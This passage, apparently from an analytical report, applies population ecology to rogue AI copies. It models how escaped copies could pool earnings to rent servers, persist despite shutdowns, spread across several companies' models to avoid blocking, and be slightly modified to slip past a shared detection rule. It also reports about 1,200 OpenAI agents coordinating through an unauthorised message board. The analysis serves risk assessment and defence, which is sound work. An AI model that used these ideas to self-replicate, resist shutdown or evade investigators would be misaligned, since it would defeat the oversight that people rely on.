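A model's average error rate does not show how often its copies fail together. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake in 10% of its decisions. If each copy's risk is independent, 100 copies facing the same decision will almost never all make the mistake. If the model instead always fails in one situation out of ten and never in the others, all 100 fail together 10% of the time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to put many copies in the same situation and record how often all of them fail.

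### Copies that cooperate

A copy of an AI model doesn't need a mate, but it may still be unable to survive alone. Suppose a suitable server costs $1,000 a month and each copy can earn $50 a month. One copy can't afford the server, but twenty can pool their earnings to rent it and store backups there. The copies then face an Allee effect, which a large enough group can overcome, much as bark beetles overwhelm a tree together.

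On an S-shaped curve with $a = 0.0001$ and $c = 2$, ten copies have a 1% chance of establishing and 100 have a 63% chance. If ten independent copies also had a 1% chance between them, 100 would have about a 10% chance. Treating cooperating copies as independent founders can greatly underestimate the risk from a large group.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 separate OpenAI agents worked together through an unauthorised message board in July 2026.

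Cooperation can also create a shared weakness. If the copies use one message board or bank account, an investigator who finds it may be able to find all of them. Suppose cooperation raises each copy's chance of persisting from 1% to 10% but adds a 30% risk that investigators find the shared channel and remove every copy. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one persists rises from 18% to 61%. With 1,000 copies, it falls from almost 100% to 70%, because cooperation can barely improve the group's chance but still adds the risk of losing every copy.

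Identical copies might cooperate more easily because they would tend to choose the same plan without discussing it. But this could also lead them all to attack the same computer or hide in the same place.

### What to count as a founder

The crayfish in Lake Reilingen can be counted as 192,000 individuals or as one clone. The number of individuals matters for predation, since a heron eats individuals. If a disease can kill every crayfish of that clone, the number of clones is more important. AI copies can also be counted either way, and the best unit to count depends on the danger.

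When the risk is hardware failure or an owner switching a machine off, the natural unit to count is the instance, a single running copy of the model. Even then, a hundred instances on one rented server count as one founder if the most likely accident is the owner canceling the account. Weights stored on a disk are more like a dormant seed. They do nothing until someone or something runs them, but they can survive a shutdown that ends every running instance.

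For weaknesses in the model itself, it makes more sense to count different sets of weights. Model names are an unreliable guide to how different the weights are. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. Counting them as two independent models would probably overestimate the variety.

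An agent's persona, its set of text files, is another possible unit because it can move from one model to another. A thousand agents that share a persona and depend on one company's model may all stop when that company blocks them. If the persona can use models from three companies, and each independently has a 50% chance of blocking it, the chance that all three block it is 12.5%. But the text files may have a weakness that changing models would not remove, such as a distinctive phrase that every company can search for.

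### How modification restores variety

Clones accumulate genetic differences over time. Maiakovska and colleagues found that clonal crayfish from Europe and Madagascar had already begun to diverge. However, only 4% of the variants they identified were in protein-coding parts of the genome, so many of the differences may not affect survival.

People can quickly modify an AI model by training it further or giving it new instructions and tools, but a modified copy may keep most of the original's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that can process images with the text-only model it was apparently based on. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One detection rule might still catch many modified versions of a model.

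A very small change can protect a copy if it removes the weakness that the copies share. After Hutchins stopped most copies of WannaCry, versions appeared that checked a different address or none. In August 2018, a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.
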